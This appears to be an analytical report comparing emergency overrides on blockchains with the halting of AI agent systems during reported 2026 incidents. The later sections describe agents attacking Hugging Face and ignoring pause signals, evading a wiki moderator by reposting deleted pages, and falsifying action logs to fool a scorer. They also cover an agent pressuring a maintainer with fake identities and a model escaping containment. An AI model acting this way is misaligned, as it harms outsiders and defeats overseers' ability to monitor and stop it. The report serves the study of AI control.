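Temporary powers need an end date that their holders cannot postpone. Steem's witnesses set none. They asked Sun to satisfy them about his intentions first, so they alone would have decided when the emergency was over, but the exchanges helped to vote them out. Steemit's team gave itself four to six weeks. In May 2020, after that time had passed, the witnesses then running Steem used another hard fork to take about 23.6 million tokens from 64 accounts, many belonging to people who had supported Hive.

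People who have installed a freeze once can usually install it again, as Arbitrum's council can, so a vote of approval should cover only a single act. Gross similarly insists that extralegal measures are for "this time and this time only".

### Whether voters can still refuse

A vote on something that has already happened may offer no real choice. Reijers and colleagues argue that users who installed Ethereum's new software in 2016 were legitimizing a decision that others had made for them, rather than exercising their own will. They compare these users to Roman citizens who answered the Senate's call to defend the Republic after it declared a public danger, giving popular backing to a decision the Senate had already made. A "no" vote on Sui would likewise only have left the money frozen.

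Refusing to follow the majority to a new chain probably becomes harder as people have more to lose. Someone with a small balance can afford to stay on the abandoned chain. If staying would wipe out a person's savings, it makes little sense to say that they joined the majority voluntarily.

Voters who cannot reverse an override can still refuse to excuse the people who carried it out. By 1807 Congress could not undo Captain Little's capture of the *Flying Fish*, but it could have left him to pay the damages himself. A DAO could remove the signers from its council, end their pay or require them to compensate anyone they wrongly harmed. Refusal has consequences only if those people have something to lose, and anonymous validators with small deposits may not.

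Voters have more choice if an override expires unless they vote to extend it. Ackerman's emergency powers lapse unless the legislature votes to renew them, so deadlock ends them. A freeze could likewise release an account after a fixed period unless voters extended it. This would be risky after a theft, because low turnout would return the money to the thief. Nobody had stolen anything on Steem, so a freeze of Sun's votes alone could have expired after a few weeks unless the other token holders chose to continue it.

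## What an override costs in trust, and for how long

Even an override that users voted for can leave them trusting the system less. Defenders of fixed rules predict lasting damage, because people who have seen the rules broken once will expect it to happen again. Those who favor overrides predict relief, because users may be quicker to abandon a system that lets thieves keep everything. These are the main protocol cases:

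| Case | Who acted | Mandate | Speed and share of funds saved | Lasting split | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, March 2013 | Developers and two mining pools | None | Decision in 40 minutes, repair in six hours; no theft to stop | No | Developers kept their informal influence |
| Ethereum, 2016 | Developers, miners and users | Advisory coin vote | 33 days; 100% on the new chain, nothing on the old one | Yes, Ethereum Classic | No standing power, but users could fork again |
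| VeChain, December 2019 | Foundation and validators | Community vote after the theft | Under three weeks; 66% | No | A public blocklist |
| Steem, February 2020 | Elected witnesses | Election, but no rule on freezes | Nine days after the company's sale; no theft to stop | Yes, Hive | Later witnesses seized 23.6 million tokens |
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | Project team and validators | None | Hours; about 80% | No | A public blacklist in the software |
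| Sui, May 2025 | Validators | None for the freeze, a stake vote for the recovery | Freeze began in about two hours, vote took a week; 73% | No | Private blocklists in validators' files |
| StakeWise, November 2025 | Seven signers | Emergency role created in advance | $20.7 million recovered | No | Team asked token holders to give up the power |
| Gnosis Chain, late 2025 | Validators, then the community | Community approval for the hard fork | About 30 days; all $9.4 million of the frozen funds | No | Team discussed criteria for future cases |
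| Flow, December 2025 | Validators and a council | Limits that the validators set | About $3.9 million escaped | No | Validators can halt the chain again |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Nine of 12 council members | General emergency powers | Days; 24% | No | Council can repeat the seizure |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 | Nine of 12 council members | General emergency powers | Four hours; under 0.5% | No | Council can repeat the seizure |

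The percentages for Sui and Arbitrum count money that someone froze, whether or not the victims have received it.

Only two of the eleven overrides led to a lasting split. Dissenters on Ethereum and Steem could copy the chain and carry on without the majority. Arbitrum's users had no such option, so the lack of a split there is weak evidence that they were content.

### Ethereum and Ethereum Classic

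Ether lost a third of its value within hours of the theft on June 17, 2016, according to Osterrieder's university lecture *The DAO Fork* (2025). No override had happened yet, and although some traders may have been reacting to the prospect of a rescue, the theft itself probably caused most of the fall. Any comparison that starts before June 17 therefore attributes the damage from the theft to the override.

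About six weeks after the fork, neither prediction looked right, since Ethereum had not collapsed but had not fully recovered. Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, reported that its market value was roughly 15% below its level before The DAO launched. Ethereum Classic was worth $119 million, making it the sixth-largest cryptocurrency.

The gap then widened between July 2016 and December 2017, when ether rose 60-fold and Ethereum Classic's coin rose 17-fold, by Osterrieder's figures. Both rose during a cryptocurrency boom, so the difference between the gains is more informative than either gain alone. Buyers who thought the refund had ruined Ethereum could choose Ethereum Classic, which had the same history and nearly the same software but no refund, yet demand for ether grew much faster.

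Comparing the two chains' prices is the closest thing this subject has to a controlled experiment, but the chains differed in more than the refund. Ethereum also kept most of the businesses and users, which attract buyers regardless of the refund. The prices show that these advantages outweighed any harm from the override, but they can't show whether Ethereum would have grown even faster if the theft had never forced a choice about whether to override.

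### The attacks of August 2020

Four years later, attackers exploited Ethereum Classic's small size. In a 51% attack, someone who controls more than half of a chain's mining power secretly builds a longer version of its recent history and then publishes it. Everyone's software switches to the longer version, and payments that appeared only in the old one vanish. The attacker can therefore sell coins, collect the money and then erase the sale.

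Ethereum Classic suffered three 51% attacks in one month. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) reports that the first two replaced 3,693 and about 4,000 blocks, and the third replaced more than 7,000. Bitquery (2020), a data company that analyzed the first attack, concluded that the attacker had rented outside computing power. The damage was worse because different versions of the chain's software responded differently.

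The chain's founders had refused to reverse one theft, but strangers later rewrote its recent history three times. Rules against reversing payments offer little protection if a chain has too few miners to enforce them.

But the old chain was harmed because it was the smaller half of the split, and the attacks don't show that refusing an override is dangerous in itself. Bitquery notes that any chain of this type can be attacked in the same way when computing power is cheap to rent. If most miners had stayed on the old chain in 2016, the chain with the refund would probably have been the easy target. The harm was still growing four years after the override.

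Bitquery has since removed Ethereum Classic from the networks it supports. That is one firm's business decision, but it is consistent with fewer people building on the chain.

### Steem and Hive

Vitalik Buterin and Justin Sun had both treated size as the test of who won the dispute over Steem. Steem was ahead in users ten months after the split. In *User migration across Web3 online social networks*, Galdeman, Zignani and Gaito followed accounts on both chains until January 2021. They counted users as having stayed on Steem or moved to Hive if at least 75% of their activity in their latest active month was on that chain. Of those who had been posting, voting or following others just before the split, 54.8% had stayed on Steem. The rest had moved to Hive, used both or stopped.

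The leaders chose differently. Of 21 accounts that had often served as top witnesses, 11 had moved to Hive. They may have cared more about how the chain was run or had more to lose, since Sun's side had taken their paid positions.

Users who stayed didn't necessarily approve of Sun. *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks through Network Structure* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2025) found that people in close-knit groups that exchanged money were more likely to stay, while groups on the margins were more likely to leave. Galdeman and colleagues found that the share who moved was 11.7 percentage points higher among people who had dealt with the leading witnesses. Many users apparently went where their contacts and income were. Leaders may have persuaded their followers, or people may have followed leaders who already shared their views.

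The data contain 994 million social actions on Steem and 206 million on Hive, but these totals are not directly comparable because Steem's includes nearly four years before Hive existed.

The split's effect on behavior seems to have faded. In *User Migration in Blockchain-Based Online Social Networks*, Dileo and Zignani (2025) trained a model to summarize how each user interacted with others. The migration at first polarized these patterns, but this gradually diminished over the following months. People can settle into new routines without regaining their trust, so this is only indirect evidence of how long the damage lasted.

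Steem has survived the freeze, the takeover and the later seizure of tokens. The *Steem Blockchain 24-Hour Report* (2026) for August 14–15 shows about 74,000 transactions in a day and 56 active witnesses. Votes made up nearly two-thirds of the activity.

### What thefts do to a token's price

The cost of a theft without an override is a useful baseline for judging what an override costs. Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer (2025), in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, studied 22 attacks on 14 DAOs between 2020 and 2022. For each attack, they chose up to six other tokens whose prices had moved closely with the victim's over the previous months. They compared the victim's token with these every six hours, from one day before the public announcement to two days after. This comparison helps separate the effect of the attack from a fall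 in the whole market.

In 12 of the 22 cases, the victim's token fell significantly, by an average of 13.5% and a range of 1.5% to 59.3%. If a token drops 13% after a theft and an override, the theft alone may therefore have caused the drop.

The count of 12 is probably too high. An attack qualified if any one of 11 six-hour readings passed a lenient significance test, which had a 5% chance of falsely detecting a fall each time. If the readings were independent, about 43% of attacks would qualify by chance (1 − 0.95¹¹). Prices six hours apart are related, so the true figure is lower, but a few of the 12 could easily be due to chance.

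A three-day window also can't show lasting damage. For ordinary companies, Kitzler and colleagues cite one study in which firms were 15% to 18% behind similar firms a year after disclosing a security breach. They cite another that found no significant effect over periods of up to five years. Other events are more likely to affect the results over longer periods, so they could explain more of what a study finds.

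Forks are even harder to study this way because they often happen on the same day or in quick succession, which makes it impractical to isolate one with the usual method. *The forking effect* (2023) reports that prices remain unusually volatile for three days after a fork, and that the result holds for hard forks alone. But the study covers changes to a blockchain's rules in general, and the three-day figure measures how long a change unsettles traders. That may have little to do with whether users think anyone had the right to make the change.

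Kitzler and colleagues mention one finding that supports the case for overrides. An earlier study linked DAO decisions meant to improve security with unusually good returns. But such decisions include much more than emergency powers.

### The tone of online posts

The tone scores that Elem and Talmon collected are a more direct test of acceptance. They run from −1 to +1 and cover up to 20 posts about each of seven interventions, and three larger sets of general posts from Twitter. The scoring program, VADER, looks up each post's words in a list of positive and negative terms and adjusts for features such as punctuation.

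| Subject | Posts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering funds (general) | 50 | +0.236 |
| StakeWise | 20 | +0.210 |
| Liqwid | 20 | +0.204 |
| Flow | 20 | +0.167 |
| BNB | 20 | +0.095 |
| Anchor | 20 | −0.004 |
| Gnosis Chain and Balancer | 3 | −0.034 |
| Emergency pauses (general) | 50 | −0.128 |
| Aave | 20 | −0.201 |
| Hacks (general) | 48 | −0.267 |

The overall figure of +0.028 is the average of the ten scores in the table, not of the 271 posts, so the three posts about Gnosis Chain count as much as 50 posts about recovering funds. If every post counts equally, the average is about +0.007. The 123 posts about particular interventions average about +0.076. Elem and Talmon call BNB's +0.095 neutral, so it is odd to interpret the much smaller overall figure as acceptance.

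The scores may also reflect the subject more than people's opinions. Posts tend to use cheerful words for recoveries and grim ones for hacks. A word list could count several words in "good, they froze the stolen money before the attacker escaped" as negative, even though the writer approves, and could score a polite objection as positive.

The choice of posts is also a problem. The BNB case is from May 2025, so it isn't the chain's October 2022 halt. The table leaves out the 2016 fork and Sui's freeze, two of the most disputed overrides. There are no scores from before each intervention for comparison, and people who left in disgust may never have posted. Elem and Talmon use the scores to adjust the standing cost, which assumes that tone affects trust without testing whether it does.

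### Bybit's scan of 166 blockchains

Sui's freeze prompted Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), which scanned 166 blockchains that the exchange supports and found 16 that could already freeze funds. Five of these, including BNB Chain and VeChain, publish the blocked addresses in their code. Ten, including Sui, keep the list in private files on validators' computers. The last, HECO, stores it in a smart contract that an administrator can update immediately.

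Many of the 19 chains that could add a freeze belong to the Cosmos family, whose software already blocks certain internal accounts. Extending this block to a thief's address would require a hard fork and some new code, and Bybit found no Cosmos chain that had done it.

Bybit used an AI model to filter the chains, then checked the results by hand. The hand checks caught some false alarms. On Symbol, for example, the model had misclassified a feature that lets users block unwanted senders as a power to freeze anyone's funds. Missed freezing powers are harder to catch. Bybit at first missed one on Plume because the relevant code was in a separate repository, and it may have missed others.

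The search also covered only existing code, which is a poor guide to what people can do in an emergency. Bybit examined Sonic, Berachain, Flow and Stellar but put none of them on either list. Between October 2025 and February 2026, people froze accounts or stopped transactions on all four. Arbitrum was among the 19 "potential" cases, and its council moved the Kelp thief's ether five months after Bybit published the list.

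Many users were angry when the findings came out. ForkLog quotes one who wrote that "if someone else can freeze your money, it's not your money." The trading firm ACY Securities replied that Bybit was using "scare tactics", since anyone could read the code. This defense is fair for BNB Chain but weaker for Sui. Sui had been able to block addresses since April 2023, but according to Bybit the public learned of it only when validators used it two years later. Anyone could have found the function in the code, but the list of blocked addresses was private.

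Bybit (2025) said when announcing the findings that open safety mechanisms would "help build lasting trust". This is plausible, but Bybit has no evidence for it because it did not compare deposits or users on chains with public lists, private lists and no list.

The argument over Sui doesn't seem to have deterred developers, at least. Aptos, a blockchain that uses the same programming language as Sui, added its own address filter on July 4, 2025, six weeks after the Cetus theft. Its developers had watched that argument and apparently decided that having the filter was worth the criticism.

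### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Price is a poor measure of trust, because speculators can buy a coin they don't trust and users can keep trusting a coin whose price is falling. The *Steemit vs Hive Price & Volume Comparison* (2026) shows that Steem's token lost 27% in the eight days to February 5, 2026, nearly six years after the split. If a loss of that size had come just after an override, it would have looked like evidence that the override had damaged trust.

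Deposits are a better measure of trust, since people who fear a freeze can withdraw their money. But the dollar value of deposits falls whenever coin prices fall, so a fair comparison would count coins and look at similar chains over the same period. Validator numbers are a weaker measure of trust, particularly on a chain like Sui, where many validators depend on stake from a foundation.

Elem and Talmon's sample and Bybit's are also likely to miss any project that closed because an override drove away too many users. Elem and Talmon chose their 52 closely checked cases partly because they could confirm the details in official reports, which a collapsed project is less likely to publish. Bybit examined only chains that it still supported.

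Overrides tend to follow large thefts, which make the aftermath look worse whether or not the override itself did harm. They also need operators who can coordinate quickly, and a well-organized project may recover faster for other reasons. These biases work in opposite directions, and eleven cases over 13 years are too few to estimate either.

Researchers could better estimate the effect of an override with existing data. Elem and Talmon list 130 incidents in which someone intervened and 471 in which someone could have but nobody did. A study could match thefts of similar size from the two groups and apply Kitzler and colleagues' method to both. The difference between the two price falls would reasonably estimate what the override itself cost or saved in the first few days.

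### What survives these doubts

Some conclusions don't depend on separating causes. Ethereum grew after its 2016 override, which refutes the strongest prediction against overrides, that one exception makes a blockchain worthless. Attackers also rewrote the history of Ethereum Classic, which had refused the exception, so refusing all exceptions doesn't guarantee a chain's history.

The evidence also supports distinguishing splits from freezes. Splits left two communities with separate coins, and Ethereum's split was still harming the weaker of its two chains in 2020. None of the freezes or halts on BNB Chain, Sui and Flow produced a rival chain. This doesn't make freezes more legitimate, since users who object to one may find it harder to leave.

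Opponents of overrides were right that they set precedents. BNB Chain, Sui and VeChain kept their power to block addresses, and Arbitrum's council made a second seizure about six months after its first. Of the teams in the table, only StakeWise's asked its token holders to give up the power it had used.

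## Who has halted AI agent systems so far, and on what authority

Companies that run AI agents have been able to stop them without a vote, a council or a court order because they control the computers. They can end a job as soon as they notice a problem, but in 2026 they often noticed late. Agents did things to outsiders that nobody had asked for, and several of those outsiders had to respond before the people running the agents did.

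### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using agents that were meant to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Many had tasks with no solution and were looking for clues about how the test was scored.

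Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. They cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after the break-in. Three days later, staff still didn't know whose agents they were, so they couldn't ask the company running them to stop them.

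Hugging Face was using an owner's ordinary right to remove an intruder, which covered only its own network, so it could lock the agents out but not switch them off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI received an alert on July 19 and began stopping the test runs that day, eight days after the break-in. It publicly admitted its involvement on July 21.

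Hugging Face's actions may not be the only reason the attack on its servers ended. A large share of the agents' runs ended around the start of July 12, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, and METR does not know why.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know how serious the earlier findings were. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". OpenAI's complete control over its machines did not ensure that employees who saw the danger knew they could stop the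 agents, or that the people with authority to do so understood the risk.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days, but the agreed scope of their work excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Their report therefore can't show whether OpenAI stopped the agents as soon as it reasonably could have.

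### Orders from one agent to another

METR found that the agents also used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to halt one another and avoid interfering with each other's work. During the attack, one agent asked the rest to hold while it prepared its next step, and others waited for its permission to continue. In other cases, agents ignored requests to pause.

These signals coordinated the attack more than they restrained it. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after identifying the break-in as unauthorized in its written reasoning. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as "GO authorization" and carried on, although the second agent had no more authority than the first.

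Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the refusals did little to slow the attack. Of 533 agents that METR tracked from before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no right to give them, which may help.

### The moderator of a German wiki

In May, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks began sharing answers on DSEWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator was cleaning up their posts on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from June 16. When they detected that someone was deleting pages, they posted backup copies.

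The moderator had the authority to delete the pages but could not stop the agents from writing new ones. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on June 21 and that the editing stopped the next day, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2. OpenAI probably ended the job, though Willison only presumes this. If the visitors were OpenAI staff, someone at the company was looking at messages between its agents almost three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

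OpenAI did not disclose the episode until outside researchers published the evidence in September. It said it had treated the behavior as a research question, and that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases. Without a standard, the company that stops the agents also decides whether the people affected learn whose agents they were.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

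The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem while testing seven models in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, and in 10 of them agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

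A human maintainer refused. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and within an hour the institute had ended every run, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25. AISI had no system for monitoring this test live, and the alert came from its general security monitoring. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

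AISI is part of the government, but it ended the runs as the agents' operator, with the same authority a company would have had. GitHub, which hosted the project, helped remove what the agents had left behind and confirmed that some of their actions had broken its terms of service. AISI contacted the people affected only after the runs were over. The maintainer had volunteered to review code from strangers, not to take part in a test of an AI model.

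Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published the same day in October, examines why the model did not stay within the limits of its task.

The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. A supervisor deciding whether to stop an agent may let it continue after reading "these people are simulated" in its reasoning.

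### Four intrusions that Anthropic found in old records

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered third-party systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its agents' actions, and disclosed them on July 30. In August it found the fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. That intrusion had happened in January, so Anthropic was far too late to halt it and could only notify the people affected. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The company also paused some of its training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue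 agent hacks* (2026).

### OpenAI's failed shutdown and the 35-second stop

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and introduced a time limit for responding to alarms. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. An hour is a long time for an agent that works at machine speed, but the rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, so staff no longer need to prove danger to stop a run.

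On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

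OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved. TechSpot reports that the other work was to restart once OpenAI had confirmed that its fixes worked and done more testing to try to defeat them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the pause became public hours after OpenAI disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

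In November OpenAI set out new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs offline, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that control had worked on September 20, and someone had given the order when acknowledging the alert, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the escape instead of nearly three hours.

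The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so the system would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision, which depends on monitors detecting those problems. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested this in hindsight, and Fortune notes research showing that written reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were apparently trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than their human supervisors, but supervisors use the same records.

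OpenAI also decides when to restart. The blogger thezvi praised the company for pausing internal use of another misbehaving model and publishing the details. But he complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment.

### Overseers by default

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed | Who stopped it | How long it took | Basis for acting | Who had no say |
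|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, later OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the agents out, OpenAI ended their runs | Two days to shut them out, eight to end the runs | Ownership of the servers, control of the agents | Hugging Face and its users |
| German wiki | A moderator | Probably OpenAI | 29 days | Control of the agents | The moderator and the wiki's users |
| AISI's test | A maintainer and AISI | AISI | About three days, including one hour after the alert | AISI was running the test | The maintainer and other GitHub users |
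| Anthropic's four cases | Anthropic, from old records | No reported halt | Seven months to discover the oldest | None used | The owners of the systems |
| OpenAI's September escape | OpenAI's monitoring system | An OpenAI employee | Nearly three hours | Control of the model | The outside chatbot's operator |

Whenever someone ended the agents' runs, the organization operating them did so, or probably did. Nobody had appointed these organizations to protect outsiders, but few people would object to a company switching off its own agents. It is harder to justify letting the company alone decide how closely to watch its agents, when to restart them and when to tell the people the agents have harmed. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence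 that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but for about three months the Australian authorities had no reason to check for themselves.

Outsiders can ask for help but may not get it in time. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and the US Senate later began investigating it, but officials have only limited legal power to force a shutdown during an attack.

When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with other companies' commercial AI services, the services' safety filters blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

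### When there is no company to call

Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No AI company could block their work, because the model was on Hugging Face's own machines. An attacker running a similar model would have the same freedom. If thousands of people run copies of an agent built on an open-weight model, each person can switch off only their own copy, and the developer can't recall the rest. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

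Platforms and hosts can still intervene without controlling the model. TechSpot reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's AI shopping agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's. Those agents have well-known owners, but Amazon could also block an anonymous agent if it could recognize it. Amazon has this right because it owns the site, whether or not an agent causes harm, so it could block a competitor's agent as easily as a dangerous one. On the German wiki, about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, so a moderator who didn't know who ran the agents could still have complained to Microsoft.

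There is the least evidence about agents that hold their own money. The developers of Spore.fun stayed involved throughout the experiment, so it can't show who would halt the agents after the developers had left, or whether a payment firm would cut off an agent that had harmed someone.

The detailed accounts from 2026 mostly exist because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had logs to search and chose to publish what they found, sometimes under pressure. An agent with no operator has nobody to do this, and its victims might not realize that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face worked out, with help from its own AI tools, that AI agents had attacked it, but could not say whose they were. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that incidents involving agents with no operator are rare. The evidence so far is also too limited to say whether a host, a payment firm, a platform or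 nobody would usually intervene.

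## Which lessons from protocols hold for AI agent systems?

Few ownerless agents have caused trouble, so the best guide to stopping one is what happened on blockchains. Those cases are more useful for some parts of the problem than for others.

### What protocols and agents have in common

Blockchain programs and AI agents both keep running unless someone stops them. The DAO's contract kept sending funds to its attacker because nobody had the power to interrupt it, and an agent with money in its wallet can keep renting the machine it runs on.

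Protocols and agent systems both also spread responsibility among many parties. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes how a bank might give a task to an agent that depends on an outside model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, all of which may depend on someone else's servers. When something goes wrong, the visible error may be several steps from its cause. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary audits tend to attribute errors to the last agent that handled the work. Its method found the true source 70% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. Establishing fault before stopping anything may therefore take a long time and still produce the wrong answer.

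Agent systems also face the same choice between speed and consent as protocols, though Alston and colleagues describe a partial exception. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who saw a problem could stop the whole line without anyone else's agreement, so many people held the power and could still use it quickly. This probably worked only because the company and its workers trusted one another, since a hostile worker could have stopped the line just as easily. The companies that host agents could follow this model for short suspensions, with each free to act on its own machines without the others' agreement.

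Lessons from protocols apply almost directly to an agent's money. Gong points out that a program can already hold a wallet and trade on a blockchain without the customer account a bank would require. The issuer of a digital dollar can freeze that wallet just as it would freeze a human thief's. Lessons about stopping the agent itself are less certain, because agents differ from protocols in five ways.

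### Copies without an original

The 2016 fork split Ethereum's one public record cleanly, and each side could follow its own version. Copying an agent doesn't settle a dispute this way. To survive a shutdown, an agent has to pass its keys and memory to its copies, as Qu and colleagues describe. Two copies with the same key can spend the same coins, and a bank or a judge may have no way to tell which is the original. If half of an agent's backers stop their copy and the other half keep theirs running, the running copy will go on harming the same people.

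An override therefore has to target something that the copies share. Qu and colleagues consider one arrangement in which every copy draws on a single wallet set up by the developer. The developer can hinder all the copies by withdrawing the money, but can't do this if each copy has its own wallet.

### Agents that respond to an override

Blockchain thieves adapted too, but the programs they attacked stayed the same while people worked on a repair. A runaway agent can react to the repair. The most advanced agent that Qu and colleagues describe would notice bans or falling profits, change its own code, test the change and undo it if the results got worse.

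According to an April 2026 paper, reliable self-modification was still an open problem. But an agent can respond to an intervention without modifying itself. For example, when someone deleted the pages of OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, the agents posted backup copies.

This weakens two practices that make blockchain overrides easier to accept: published criteria and public votes. An agent, like a thief, could plan around the criteria, and it could move its money or copies before a vote ended. Sui's validators could take days to vote because the thief's coins were already frozen. People dealing with agents would likewise need to freeze whatever they planned to debate before debating it. Hosts would also have to act at about the same time, since a shutdown at one would warn the agents on the others.

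### Agents that vote in their own case

Token-weighted voting gives power to whoever or whatever holds the tokens. Alston and colleagues describe how raiders targeted DAOs such as Rook and Mango by buying enough voting tokens to influence treasury payments, spending less on the tokens than the treasury would pay out. An agent could likewise calculate whether to buy enough tokens to influence a vote to shut it down.

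The obvious remedy is not to count votes from tokens held by the agents being judged. Similarly, company law often stops a company from voting its own shares. But the remedy works only if someone knows which wallets belong to the agents.

Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that gets around a rule requiring it to have a human owner. It sets up an empty DAO, hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and names one of its own wallets as its heir. When its owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, so the agent owns itself. The scenario is fictional, but the weakness is real. An agent with money can try to buy whatever evidence of ownership a computer will accept.

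### Records that agents write themselves

Anyone could check on the blockchain how much ether The DAO's attacker had moved. By contrast, the evidence about an AI agent is often a log of its actions and its own written reasoning, and the incidents of 2026 gave reasons to doubt both. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, sensibly recommends logs that nobody can delete, but this doesn't prevent false entries from being recorded.

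A correct result can come from faulty reasoning, so checking only the result isn't enough either. In one example, two models calculate a patient's stroke risk correctly, but one confuses the patient's age with other numbers and skips a rule, so it would probably fail on a different patient. Huang and colleagues, who give this example, propose that reviewers who have put down a deposit vote on each step of the reasoning. They offer a mathematical guarantee that this works with up to 30% of participants acting in bad faith. The guarantee would not hold if agents could buy more than 30% of the votes.

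A council or court judging an agent should therefore rely mainly on records that the agent cannot write, such as its host's network logs and its victims' statements. Payments on a blockchain are also good evidence of where money went, though not of why it was sent.

### Victims who never joined

Alston and colleagues argue that when people can easily leave a private system, oppressive managers lose them to better competitors. That pressure doesn't protect a stranger whose account an agent empties because, unlike The DAO's investors, the stranger was never a member and so has no vote and nothing to leave.

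Approval by an agent's backers therefore can't make its thefts legitimate, no matter how many of them vote. The victims' position also makes an emergency stop easier to justify than on a blockchain. Hugging Face did not need consent from OpenAI or the agents to shut intruders out of its own servers. The backers' consent matters more in deciding what happens to their money afterward.

### An invented case: 400 agents and no owner

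Suppose an anonymous team launches 400 trading agents, sells tokens in the project and disappears. Each agent keeps its own wallet key in a sealed chip. The agents rent computing from three providers, with 200 agents at North, 120 at Harbor and 80 at Delta. Token holders can vote to change the trading settings but can't stop the agents, which hold 30% of the tokens.

One night the agents begin tricking strangers into signing permissions that let them empty the strangers' wallets. They take $50,000 a minute.

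| Period | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | Victims, wallet companies, automatic safeguards | Cancel permissions, warn users, block unusual transfers |
| First day | Issuers of digital dollars, exchanges, the three providers, perhaps validators or a council | Freeze money, refuse deposits, switch off machines |
| First month | Token holders, police, courts | Change the settings, trace the makers, compel a provider to act, decide who gets the money |

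The agents take $500,000 in the first ten minutes, before most of the people with real power know about the thefts. Tether needed 37 minutes to freeze coins after the Binance theft, and Binance was a large company that could call for help. In this case, only safeguards already installed would make much difference.

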